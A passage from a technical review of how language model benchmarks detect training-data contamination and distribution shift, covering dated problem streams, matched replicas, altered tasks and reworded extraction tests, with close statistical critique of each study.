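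It is unclear what shift these tests involved. The web had many product reviews long before 2022, and the link between symptoms and diseases did not change that year. The tests also had no matching set of older reviews, so we can't tell from ChatGPT's score of 60.6 whether it did worse on new reviews than on old ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge much of this and leave a comparison with data from before 2021 to future work. DDXPlus was difficult for every model, but probably because of the task itself, which has 50 possible diseases, rather than its date.

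### New styles and new events

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, has separate tests for a changed distribution and for unseen facts. The researchers could not tell which styles of text the training corpus covered, so they used software to rewrite 872 sentences from film reviews as tweets, Shakespearean English, biblical prose and romantic poetry. The models then classified the sentiment.

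GPT-4's accuracy fell from 94.4 per cent on the original sentences to 90.6 on the tweets and 83.1 on the biblical versions. GPT-3.5's fell from 88.7 to 81.0 and 63.1. The tweets serve as a control because tweets are common on the web, so the fall on them probably comes from the rewriting. That leaves 7.5 points for GPT-4 and 17.9 for GPT-3.5 that the biblical style might explain.

Even those figures may be too high. They come from tests in which the model sometimes output less probable words. When GPT-3.5 always output the most probable word, it scored 80.1 per cent on the Shakespearean sentences instead of 64.6. Some of the looser paraphrases may also have lost the original sentiment, which would make their labels wrong.

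The style of the examples in the prompt also mattered, at least for the weaker model. GPT-3.5 scored 74.2 per cent on Shakespearean sentences after eight Shakespearean examples, and 67.7 per cent after eight in the original style. For GPT-4 the difference was only 1 point.

To test models on facts they hadn't seen, the researchers used RealtimeQA, a series of multiple-choice news quizzes. They compared 855 questions from 2020 with 263 from January to March 2023, well after September 2021, when GPT-4's knowledge of events mostly ended. They ran each set twice, once with the ordinary four options and once with "I don't know" as a fifth.

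| Model and options | 2020: correct (%) | 2020: declined (%) | 2020: correct when answering (%) | 2023: correct (%) | 2023: declined (%) | 2023: correct when answering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, four options | 73.5 | 15.9 | 87.3 | 44.5 | 35.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4, four options | 77.4 | 14.7 | 90.8 | 20.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| GPT-3.5, with "I don't know" | 69.9 | 13.7 | 81.0 | 32.3 | 50.6 | 65.4 |
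| GPT-4, with "I don't know" | 60.8 | 36.7 | 96.1 | 9.5 | 89.0 | 86.2 |

Accuracy is a poor measure of robustness to missing facts, because a model that has no information about an event should decline to answer. GPT-4 declined the 2023 questions twice as often as GPT-3.5, yet it looks much less robust when judged by accuracy alone. However, the added option to decline also led GPT-4 to decline more than a third of the 2020 questions, many of which it could answer.

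Scoring models only on the questions they attempt creates a different problem, because the set of questions then varies by model. GPT-4's 86.2 per cent in the last row comes from 25 correct answers out of 29 attempted, so its standard error is more than 6 points.

GPT-3.5 answered 169 of the questions from 2023 and got 117 right. Random guessing would get about 42 right. The researchers note that the models could readily infer some of the answers. A question about last week's news may have three implausible options, or ask about something that people expected years ago. A new event therefore doesn't always involve a fact the model hasn't seen.

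Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, repeated the comparison on small open models, with questions from 2023 and from August to December 2025. This time the models had to write the exact answer instead of choosing it. Ordinary instruction-tuned models got 6.3 per cent of the older questions right and 5.2 per cent of the newer ones. Both scores are too low to show much about the effect of the date.

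Refusal rates are more informative. Instruction-tuned models declined 24.5 per cent of the 2025 questions, models trained further with reinforcement learning for reasoning declined 16.7 per cent, and models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model declined 8.2 per cent. Models fine-tuned on written-out reasoning declined about three-quarters of both the 2023 and 2025 questions, so they had not learned to tell old events from new ones. However, Kini and colleagues' single score for "OOD robustness" is accuracy on the 2023 questions, which all predate the models' cutoffs.

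### Dated streams of problems

Researchers can keep collecting new test data and record the date of each item. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this with programming problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, recording the day of each contest. It leaves out problems with images or several acceptable answers. Where a site doesn't publish its hidden tests, GPT-4 Turbo writes programs that generate new test inputs. Each model tested writes ten programs per problem, and its score is the share that pass every test.

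For a model with cutoff T, the researchers can then compare

S_before = average score on problems with dates up to T, and S_after = average score on problems with later dates.

S_after is the fairer measure of ability. A sudden drop at T suggests that the model trained on earlier problems.

The LiveCodeBench paper describes a version with 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. The 33-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, shortly before its own release. Its base version scored about 60 per cent on problems from May and about 0 on those from September, so it had probably seen the older problems in pretraining. GPT-4o's score fell on problems released from November 2023, around its stated cutoff. If the problems had only become harder, every model's score would have fallen in the same month. But these two falls came at different times,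 and GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models had no drop as sharp. This is good evidence that problems leaked into the training data, even though there were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month.

Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady from month to month, possibly because solutions to them are rarer on the web or because the models learned less from them. So models don't necessarily score higher on problems older than the cutoff.

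Limiting the test to new problems makes it smaller. To avoid problems that had leaked into DeepSeek's training data, Jain and colleagues used only the 349 problems from September 2023 onwards in their main comparisons. They drew sets of 349 from the full 511 and estimated that the choice of problems changes scores by 1 to 1.5 per cent. This estimate is probably too low because such sets overlap heavily. The usual formula gives a standard error of up to 2.5 points for a model that solves 30 per cent of the problems.

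*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to mathematics, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. Its questions draw on recent competitions, research abstracts, news articles, film synopses and public datasets, and a program can check the answer to every question. One task is to correct typos in a new abstract, which tests a familiar skill on unseen text. Other tasks, such as logic puzzles, are new or harder versions of familiar exercises and don't depend on recent events.

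LiveBench's plan is to replace a sixth of the questions each month, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, and to keep the newest sixth private for a month. Even if the updates stay on schedule, a model with a training cutoff two months before the test could have trained on the three oldest of the six batches, so the paper's title is accurate in calling the benchmark "contamination-limited".

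White and colleagues report that the ranking of models hardly changed over the first two updates, with correlations above 0.997. But most of the test stayed the same each time, which makes these correlations less reassuring. The first update added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000. By 2026 the benchmark had grown, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record performance, collected results for 58 models on 21 of the benchmark's datasets.

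### Leaks and changes in difficulty

Among models that took every version of LiveBench, average scores fell by about 1.2 per cent between the original questions and the second update. White and colleagues conclude that the benchmark was getting harder, as they intended. But if new items are harder than old ones, a model's score will fall after its cutoff even if none of the old items leaked into its training data. Human baselines change too. *CodeGolf Bench* (2026) points out that ratings based on contestants' results at one time go out of date as people improve and contests change.

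*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) deals with this on LiveCodeBench by using control models with cutoffs later than every problem in the test. The controls have no cutoff within the period, so any change in their scores at the target model's cutoff should reflect only a change in the problems. The estimated leak is then

(S_before − S_after) for the target − (S_before − S_after) for the controls.

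Suppose the target's score falls from 50 to 35 per cent at its cutoff and the controls' score falls from 70 to 62. The estimate is then 15 − 8 = 7 points. The actual test covers 160 days on each side of GPT-4o's cutoff, with about 200 problems per side. The standard error of the target's fall alone would be nearly 5 points, so the method could easily miss a small leak.

The formula also assumes that harder problems lower everyone's score by the same number of points. If the controls are much stronger and fall from 95 to 91 per cent, the formula gives a leak of 11 points. But on the logit scale used for effective robustness, a fall from 95 to 91 is equivalent to one from 50 to about 35, so the change in difficulty could explain the target's whole fall. It is therefore much safer to use controls close to the target in ability.

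Subtracting the controls' fall could also cause the opposite error, hiding part of the target's leak. White and colleagues cite evidence that models do better on older contest problems that appear more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If older problems have had more time to spread, the controls may also have memorised more of them, and part of their fall would come from that memorisation.

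### Questions about facts that have changed

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) object in *AntiLeakBench* that new exam questions and contest problems can rely on old knowledge. They instead generate questions automatically from facts that changed after a model's cutoff. Their program takes facts with start and end dates from Wikidata, a public database. It sorts the facts about each subject by date and looks for a change, such as Lionel Messi's team changing from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. It skips any change back to an earlier value, such as a player returning to a former club.

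It then finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change and checks that the summary mentions both Messi and the new team. A template supplies the question "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?" The multiple-choice version offers the new team, the old team, "Unknown" and an unrelated answer. Human checkers judged about 97 per cent of the answers correct. Updating the test requires only a new copy of Wikidata, so it avoids the labour that has slowed other benchmarks. Some of the options could be better, however. In the published example, the unrelated answer is "Prime Minister of Romania", which is easy to rule out because it is not a sports team.

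Wu and colleagues tested 12 models and found that scores commonly fell after the cutoff, which they take as a sign that the earlier questions were likely contaminated. The drop may have another cause, because this is a reading test with the Wikipedia article in the prompt. The article agrees with what the model learned until the cutoff but contradicts it afterwards, and the model may then answer from its training instead of the article. A model could also know ordinary facts, such as which team Messi played for in 2022, without ever training on a test item.

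Irrelevant text had a large effect too. Mistral 7B gave the exact answer 65.4 per cent of the time with only the right article in the prompt, but 7.3 per cent of the time with seven unrelated articles added. A low score on the harder version therefore mostly reflects trouble with long prompts.

The claim that the test is "strictly contamination-free" is also too strong. A Wikipedia article revised after the cutoff may be nearly identical to the version in the training corpus. The changed fact may also have been public before its start date, because clubs often announce a transfer before the player joins. AntiLeakBench is better at producing unseen facts than a quiz or contest, but its facts are all similar, and the method doesn't extend easily to programming or summarising.

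### How dates can mislead

A dataset's contents are often older than the dataset itself. Customers could have written the Flipkart reviews years before anyone released the collection, and new text-to-SQL benchmarks can use databases drawn from older public sources. LiveCodeBench reduces this risk by dating each problem separately. But it uses the contest date, and the organisers may have adapted an older problem. Jain and colleagues claim only that a model has not seen the exact problem. LiveBench rewords competition questions and changes the order of the answers, which makes recitation harder but leaves the solution method unchanged. Searching for semantic duplicates would help more, but researchers can do this only if they have the training corpus.

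Cutoffs are also vague. Jain and colleagues place GPT-4o's in November 2023, while *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* uses October. Some developers don't publish a cutoff, and a published date may not cover later post-training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* traces one agent's knowledge of hidden test requirements to post-training, so relying on the base model's cutoff is risky. When there is no published cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is safer because training has to finish before release, but leaves less test data. Neither date helps if the model can search the web during the test, since it can then look up anything published by that day.

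Benchmarks that rely on new data most often fail because people stop adding items. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the latest version of LiveCodeBench, v6, contains 1,055 problems and ends in April 2025, so it has no unseen problems for models with later training cutoffs. The last public set of LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder benchmark by a different team, covers July to September 2025. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, which test software repair, were still getting new tasks in October 2026.

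Developers continue to report scores on the old problems. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a model report from March, uses 454 LiveCodeBench problems from August 2024 to May 2025. Such scores allow comparison with earlier models, but the problems' dates no longer protect against leaks if the training data are more recent. In September, *MAS-OPD* (2026) still called LiveCodeBench v6 "continuously updated" and well suited to testing models on unseen problems, although the benchmark's newest problem was by then about 17 months old.

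## Newly written copies of old tests and altered versions of known tasks

Researchers who don't want to rely on dates can write new test items, either by matching the style and difficulty of an old test or by changing what its tasks require.

A matched replica is a newly written test set that equals an old one in style and difficulty. In one problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year. A replica would replace this with a problem that has an unrelated story but takes about as much work to solve. Because only the items change, a model that scores lower on the replica probably had some advantage on the old items.

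An altered version of the problem about James's letters could add that he takes four weeks off, which changes the answer from 624 to 576. A model that still answers 624 has solved the original problem instead of the one in the prompt.

A perfect replica removes the c(m − g) that recall adds to a model's score, where c is the share of items recalled, m the accuracy on them and g the accuracy on the rest. On altered items, recall can do harm. If h is the model's accuracy on altered versions of the recalled items, and g′ its accuracy on altered versions of the others, its score falls by

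c(m − h) + (1 − c)(g − g′).

In the earlier example (c = 0.3, m = 0.95, g = 0.6), the score would fall by 10.5 points on a replica. If the old answers mislead the model so that h is only 0.3, and the changes add no difficulty (g′ = g), the score would fall by 19.5 points on the altered test. Altered tasks are therefore more sensitive to recall. But if the changes make the tasks harder, the score falls even when c is zero.

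### GSM1k

GSM1k is a set of 1,205 problems written to match GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) reports that people wrote the problems without using language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and received a target number of solution steps, so that the two sets would have about the same mix of short and long solutions. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final audit. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, so the researchers dropped another 170 problems to correct the difference.

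The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets in other ways. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k. With so few people, the margin of error on that difference is roughly ±0.8 problems, so a moderate difference in difficulty could easily go undetected. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, older models whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets, but they probably solve too few such problems for a difference to show.

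The researchers ran the tests between April and July 2024, so the results don't cover newer models. Accuracy fell by up to about 8 percentage points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k than on the original test in almost every version and size. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

For a model with accuracy near 55 per cent, the margin of error on such a drop is about ±4 points, and the largest of many drops is usually partly due to chance. The pattern within model families is better evidence than the largest drop. Harder problems in the new test can't explain the pattern either, because many other models, both weak and strong, showed almost no drop.

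Models whose scores fell sharply could still solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, so its GSM8K score overstated its ability, but it still solved over half of the GSM1k problems. Llama 2 70B, which has more than 25 times as many parameters, solved about as many.

The leading models' scores may have fallen only slightly because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data, or because the models are good enough at school mathematics that leaked items hardly help. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Similarly, Baidu's ERNIE model could recite most of OpenBookQA but gained only about a point from having memorised it. A matched replica can therefore show that a leak has raised a score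 but not that a strong model's training data were clean.

To look for memorisation more directly, the researchers calculated the average log-probability per character that each model assigned to GSM8K's test items. Models that assigned the items higher probabilities tended to have larger falls, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, but the detailed analysis gives it as the correlation itself, which makes the relationship fairly weak.

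There were also clear exceptions. Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest log-probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet their accuracy fell by similar amounts. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K items in the public training corpus, gave the test items high probabilities but showed almost no fall. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest falls but gave the items fairly low probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its reward model, which scored solutions during training, may have passed on information about GSM8K's answers. Developers can also raise a model's score on an old test by training on similar problems or by choosing the version of the model that scores best on it. A fall on a replica therefore includes all of these effects as well as the effect of leaked items.

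### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* changes the details of known problems but keeps the method of solution. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and added conditions to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 new sets of 100 problems. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that should not affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the 25 models tested.

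| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Twenty-two of the 25 models scored lower on the versions with new names and numbers than on the originals. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into the training data, and hypothesise that the models imitate reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning logically.

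Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) disputed the statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*. Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a test that treats a model's score on the originals, such as Phi-3.5-mini's 88.0, as a known value, and asks whether the average of the 50 new sets differs from it. The 50 scores have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so their average has a standard error of only 3.4/√50 ≈ 0.5, and a fall of 5.9 points looks highly significant. But the 88.0 is also uncertain, because it comes from only 100 problems. Ivanova and colleagues instead compared the old and new scores as two separate samples, and found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, while 1 did significantly better. Mirzadeh and colleagues later acknowledged that their results are not significant under these assumptions.

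Two of those four significant results may be due to mistakes in the data. In the published table, the base models Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b each have exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new versions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, although the scores on the originals differ. Someone may have copied the wrong figures.

Comparing the scores on the old and new problems as separate samples is too cautious, because both come from the same 100 templates. We can instead treat the original problems as one more set and see where a model's score on them falls among its scores on the 50 new sets. Phi-3.5-mini's original score is 1.7 standard deviations above its average on the new sets, and that of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B is 2.6 above, so some of the small models probably had an advantage on the original problems. GPT-4o's original score is almost exactly average, so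 it shows no sign of an advantage.

Chance alone would produce at least as much variation between the 50 sets as Mirzadeh and colleagues found, though they also took this variation as a sign of fragile reasoning. If a model gets 82 per cent of independent problems right, its scores on sets of 100 will have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, slightly more than Phi-3.5-mini's 3.4.

The new problems may also be harder. The original problem behind the paper's example template has a total of 62 and an answer of 14, but the template draws totals from 100 to 500 and answers from 85 to 200. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models make mistakes adding numbers of different lengths. From this they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 86.6 per cent of the time with numbers close to the original's, and 82.1 per cent with the template's. This 4.5-point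 difference is most of the model's 5.9-point fall. For Llama 3 8B the estimated difference was 0.8 points, and its score did not fall. Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that answers in the new set are only slightly longer overall and that modern models can handle such numbers. One template can't settle this, but the estimate for Phi-3.5-mini shows how a seemingly harmless change can make a test harder.

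### Irrelevant clauses

The drops in the last column of the table are far too large to be due to chance, and Ivanova and colleagues agree that they are significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Two models subtracted the five small kiwis from the total. When the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem, none with an irrelevant clause, several models' scores hardly changed, though some weaker models improved a lot.

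However, some of the added clauses are ambiguous. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably think the question is about the food left afterwards. A model that subtracts the donated items may have understood the arithmetic but interpreted the question differently.

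A repeat of the experiment in March 2026 suggests that ambiguity explains most of the effect, at least for stronger models. The testers ran GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They didn't have the original altered problems, so they had Opus write 945 new ones and asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether each added clause was irrelevant. It accepted only 117. On the unfiltered problems, scores fell about as far as in the original paper, but on the 117 no model lost more than about 2 points, and none of the losses was statistically distinguishable from zero. A set this small could miss a loss of a few points, and GPT-5.5 may also have kept the clauses that are easiest for language models to ignore. Even so, the 2024 results are not good evidence that current models fail at school mathematics when a problem contains an irrelevant fact.

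### DeepSWE and MaxxBench

Newer altered tests use programming tasks, because the best models have little left to gain on school mathematics. One of them, MaxxBench, builds on DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve with 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. According to Epoch AI, people wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects. Unlike with SWE-bench Verified, models therefore had no published fixes to learn from when the benchmark first appeared. Hand-written tests check the program's behaviour, and according to *TestJack* (2026) they are meant to accept any implementation that does what was requested.

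*DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) removed unreliable tests and changed how the benchmark runs and scores the code. Pass rates and model rankings stayed close to those of the first version. Anyone can download Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, so developers can train later models on its tasks, deliberately or by accident.

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench in October 2026. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updates the tests and reference solutions to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that such small changes sharply lowered many agents' scores, and it repeats the comparison for two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 per cent on the original tasks to 62.5 on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8 to 68.0.

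The researchers ran each original task four times and each altered task twice. Repeated runs of a task are not independent, so the margin of error on each drop is between 8 and 13 points. Both drops are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

It is much less clear that the drops in score come from training on DeepSWE, since greater difficulty alone could account for both. If the changes gave every model one more way to fail, each would lose a similar share of its successes. This is roughly what happened, with DeepSeek's model losing 18 per cent and Kimi 19. On the logit scale used for effective robustness, the shift that takes DeepSeek's model from 75.8 to 62.5 per cent would take Kimi from 83.8 to about 73. Kimi scored 68, but a difference of 5 points is well within the margin of error.

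Testing a model that finished training before Datacurve published DeepSWE would help separate the explanations. Such a model can't have trained on the original tasks, so any fall in its score would measure the added difficulty.

Failed attempts are also useful evidence. If a program meets all the original requirements and breaks only the changed one, the model has probably followed the old task. If it fails in some unrelated way, the altered task was probably just harder. Breaking only the changed requirement doesn't prove a leak, though, because lowercase filenames may go against habits the model learned from millions of ordinary projects. That would still be a failure to follow instructions, which matters to users whatever its cause.

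Both models still solved more than 60 per cent of the altered tasks. They can't have done this by copying the original fixes unchanged, though they may have remembered those fixes and adapted them.

### SWE-Bench Pro and changes in ranking

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 programming tasks. Its 731 public tasks come from open-source projects whose licences require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. Scale AI assumes that developers will leave such code out of training for legal reasons. Another 858 tasks are held out, and the remaining 276 come from the private code of 18 companies.

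At the time, most leading models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while the best two on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored about 23 per cent. This fall of almost 50 points doesn't by itself show memorisation, because the new tasks are much bigger. Scale AI reports that they require changing an average of 107 lines in 4.1 files, while *SWE-Touch* (2026) gives averages of 13 lines and 1.2 files for SWE-bench Verified.

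A change in the ranking of models can be better evidence of memorisation than a drop in scores. Suppose that, without recall, model A would solve 50 per cent of an old test and model B would solve 55. If A has memorised 40 per cent of the test and gets 95 per cent of those items right, it scores 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 68 per cent and beats B. On a new test that is 20 points harder for both, A scores 30 and B scores 35. The added difficulty lowered both scores equally, so the order changed only because A could no longer use memorised answers.

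GPT-5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.1 on the public tasks (23.1 per cent against 22.7) but lower on the private tasks (14.9 against 17.8). This reversal could easily be chance, because the two models were practically tied on the public tasks, and with 276 private tasks the margin of error on their 2.9-point difference is about ±6 points.

GPT-5's fall of 8.2 points is larger than its margin of error of about ±5. Scale AI concludes that private code gives a more realistic measure of generalisation, which is reasonable for a company that wants to know how a model will do on its own code. But the fall doesn't show that GPT-5 had memorised the public tasks, since private business software may be harder to work with. Scale AI also found that success rates varied widely between projects and programming languages, so two models with different strengths could swap ranks even if no tasks had leaked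 into their training data. The held-out tasks might offer a fairer comparison, because they apparently come from the same kind of open-source project as the public ones.

### Problems written by language models

Writing tests by hand is expensive. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME, a system that generated 1,854 multiple-choice questions for $515 from five textbooks on machine learning and finance. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a chapter without its exercises, works out a chain of reasoning that uses several of the chapter's ideas, and writes a question whose solution follows that chain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 checks each step and sends faulty questions back for repair. Checking a given solution is easier than solving the problem from scratch, which should make the answer key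 more reliable.

Experts checked a random sample of 202 questions and found 3 wrong answers, all among the 100 questions on machine learning. Islam and colleagues compare this with error rates of 5 per cent for GSM8K and 6.5 per cent for MMLU. The finance questions appear to have very few errors, but the machine learning sample is consistent with an error rate anywhere from 1 to 8 per cent, so the claim of an improvement over those benchmarks is weaker there.

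To check for contamination, three leading models were shown questions with one wrong option hidden and had to guess that option exactly. They succeeded much less often on FLAME than on three older benchmarks. But they still guessed some of FLAME's options even though its questions were new, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the question. The higher success rate on the older benchmarks may be partly due to more predictable options.

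Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were also among the 12 models that took the test. Gemini may find its own style of question easier, and a misunderstanding both models share could pass every check and count as the right answer. The comparison with other companies' models is therefore not entirely fair. It would be useful to repeat the test with questions written by a different pair of models.

FLAME's questions are new, but the ideas in them come from published textbooks. A good score shows that a model can apply those ideas to questions it hasn't seen, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar subjects. FLAME also has no older version to compare it with, so a low score can't show whether a model has memorized answers to other tests. The researchers could later use the system to make such a comparison, by publishing one set of questions and generating another from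 the same chapters in the same way. The two sets should be closely matched in difficulty without anyone having to estimate it. A model that did much better on the published set would probably have trained on it.

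## Open information extraction: does rewording change the result?

Rewording a sentence is one of the mildest ways to alter a test item, because the facts and the task stay the same. Its effect is easy to test in open information extraction (OpenIE), where a system outputs the facts a sentence states as tuples of a predicate and its arguments, without a fixed list of relations. From "I ate an apple and an orange" it should produce (I; ate; an apple) and (I; ate; an orange).

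### How CaRB scores tuples

Bhardwaj, Aggarwal and Mausam (2019) built the usual benchmark, *CaRB*, by training online workers to write reference tuples for 1,282 sentences. Workers had to extract every assertion, include only what the sentence implies, put as much relevant information as possible in each argument, and split a tuple whenever they could.

The CaRB scorer compares every system tuple with every reference tuple, matching predicate words with predicate words and argument words with argument words. For recall, it takes the largest share of each reference tuple's words that any single system tuple covers, then averages these shares. For precision, it pairs system and reference tuples one to one, best matches first, and averages the share of each system tuple's words that the paired reference tuple contains.

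Suppose one system returns a single tuple, (I; ate; an apple and an orange). It contains every word of both reference tuples, so its recall is 1. Only four of its seven words match the reference tuple it is paired with, so its precision is 4/7 ≈ 0.57 and its F1 is 0.73. A second system returns only (I; ate; an apple). Its precision is 1, and its recall is (1 + 0.75)/2 ≈ 0.88, because it contains three of the four words in the orange tuple. Its F1 is 0.93. The second system misses the orange but scores much higher, so a score can fall just because a system divides the same facts differently.

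The reference tuples are also imperfect. Bhardwaj and Mausam's team had two experts annotate 50 sentences, and the workers' tuples scored 0.78 against the experts' merged version. The experts themselves agreed at 0.83, so even a careful person would score well below 1.

### How ROBUST groups and scores sentences

*Preserving Knowledge Invariance* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROBUST, a benchmark built from the CaRB sentences. It has 4,971 sentences and 16,191 tuples. The sentences are divided into 1,272 groups, called cliques, and those in a clique are supposed to state the same facts in different ways.

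They first used AESOP, a paraphrasing model that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical outline, to produce ten rewordings of each CaRB sentence. They sampled the outlines from a large collection of paraphrases. A program then removed near-repeats by finding the two rewordings with the most similar wording and dropping one of them. If one was much shorter than the original sentence, the program dropped that one. Otherwise, it dropped the one more similar to all the others. It repeated this until few enough remained.

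Six computer science students corrected the surviving sentences and rewrote any whose meaning had changed. Nine others wrote the tuples, with one person handling each clique to keep the facts consistent. Experts checked 40 per cent of every batch and accepted the batch only if more than 90 per cent of the sample was correct. The rewriting increased the vocabulary only from 7,648 words to 7,981, so ROBUST mainly tests a shift in sentence structure.

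To score a system, Qi and colleagues run the CaRB scorer on each sentence, keep the lowest F1 in each clique and average those scores over all cliques. The table shows one clique from their error analysis, with the sentences shortened. All four sentences also include the claim that Western money won't help.

| Sentence | Reference tuples | F1 of OpenIE4 | F1 of SpanOIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They can be relieved only by changing that system" (original) | 2 | 0.486 | 0.597 |
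| "Only a change in the system" can relieve them | 3 | 0.378 | 0.414 |
| "changing the system is the only way to relieve them" | 3 | 0.553 | 0.359 |
| "What can relieve them is only to change that system" | 2 | 0.119 | 0.157 |

OpenIE4, a system based on hand-written rules, gets a ROBUST score of 0.119 on this clique, 0.367 below its score on the original sentence. Its average over the three rewordings is 0.350, only 0.136 below the original. More than half of the 0.367 drop therefore comes from counting only the worst sentence. OpenIE4 scored higher on one of the rewordings than on the original.

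For the last sentence, OpenIE4 returned a tuple with "What can relieve them" as its first argument and "is" as its predicate. The reference tuples instead have changing the system as the argument and "can relieve" as the predicate. That form would be more useful in a database, but OpenIE4's tuple is also faithful to the sentence.

The reference tuples also don't contain quite the same facts across the clique. Those for the second sentence include the Western money, which those for the original sentence leave out.

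### Results for six systems and ChatGPT

Qi and colleagues tested six OpenIE systems and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten worked examples in the prompt). The last column gives the relative drop.

| System | CaRB F1 | ROBUST F1 | Fall (points) | Share of score lost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenIE6 | 55.2 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 35 |
| OpenIE4 | 53.9 | 33.9 | 20.0 | 37 |
| OpenIE5 | 52.0 | 32.3 | 19.6 | 38 |
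| ChatGPT | 51.6 | 27.5 | 24.1 | 47 |
| RnnOIE | 49.4 | 29.0 | 20.4 | 41 |
| ClausIE | 45.5 | 29.6 | 15.9 | 35 |
| SpanOIE | 36.0 | 22.6 | 13.4 | 37 |

The paper's abstract reports a maximum drop of 23.43 F1 points, but that figure is OpenIE5's drop in precision. The largest F1 drop among the six systems is RnnOIE's, at 20.37 points. ChatGPT's F1 drop is larger than both figures.

SpanOIE lost 37 per cent of its score, slightly more than OpenIE6 did, and its scores on the example clique vary as widely as OpenIE4's. Qi and colleagues conclude that SpanOIE is relatively robust because it lost the fewest points, but its score was lower to begin with.

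SpanOIE's starting score is also in doubt. *Improving Open Information Extraction with Large Language Models* (2023) gives it 49.4 on CaRB, more than 13 points higher. Recall is almost the same in both papers (41.6 and 42.2), so the difference must come from precision, which is about 61 in one and 31 in the other. SpanOIE considers every possible span of words and can produce many doubtful tuples, so perhaps one team discarded more of them. Whatever the difference in set-up was, it changed SpanOIE's score by as much as the ROBUST test did.

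The ranking of the six systems barely changes, and only RnnOIE and ClausIE swap places. ChatGPT is the exception, as it was practically level with OpenIE5 on CaRB but fell below ClausIE and RnnOIE on ROBUST. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in multiple-choice benchmarks and similarly concluded that the benchmarks compare models reasonably well but overstate their absolute performance.

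### How much of the fall comes from the metric

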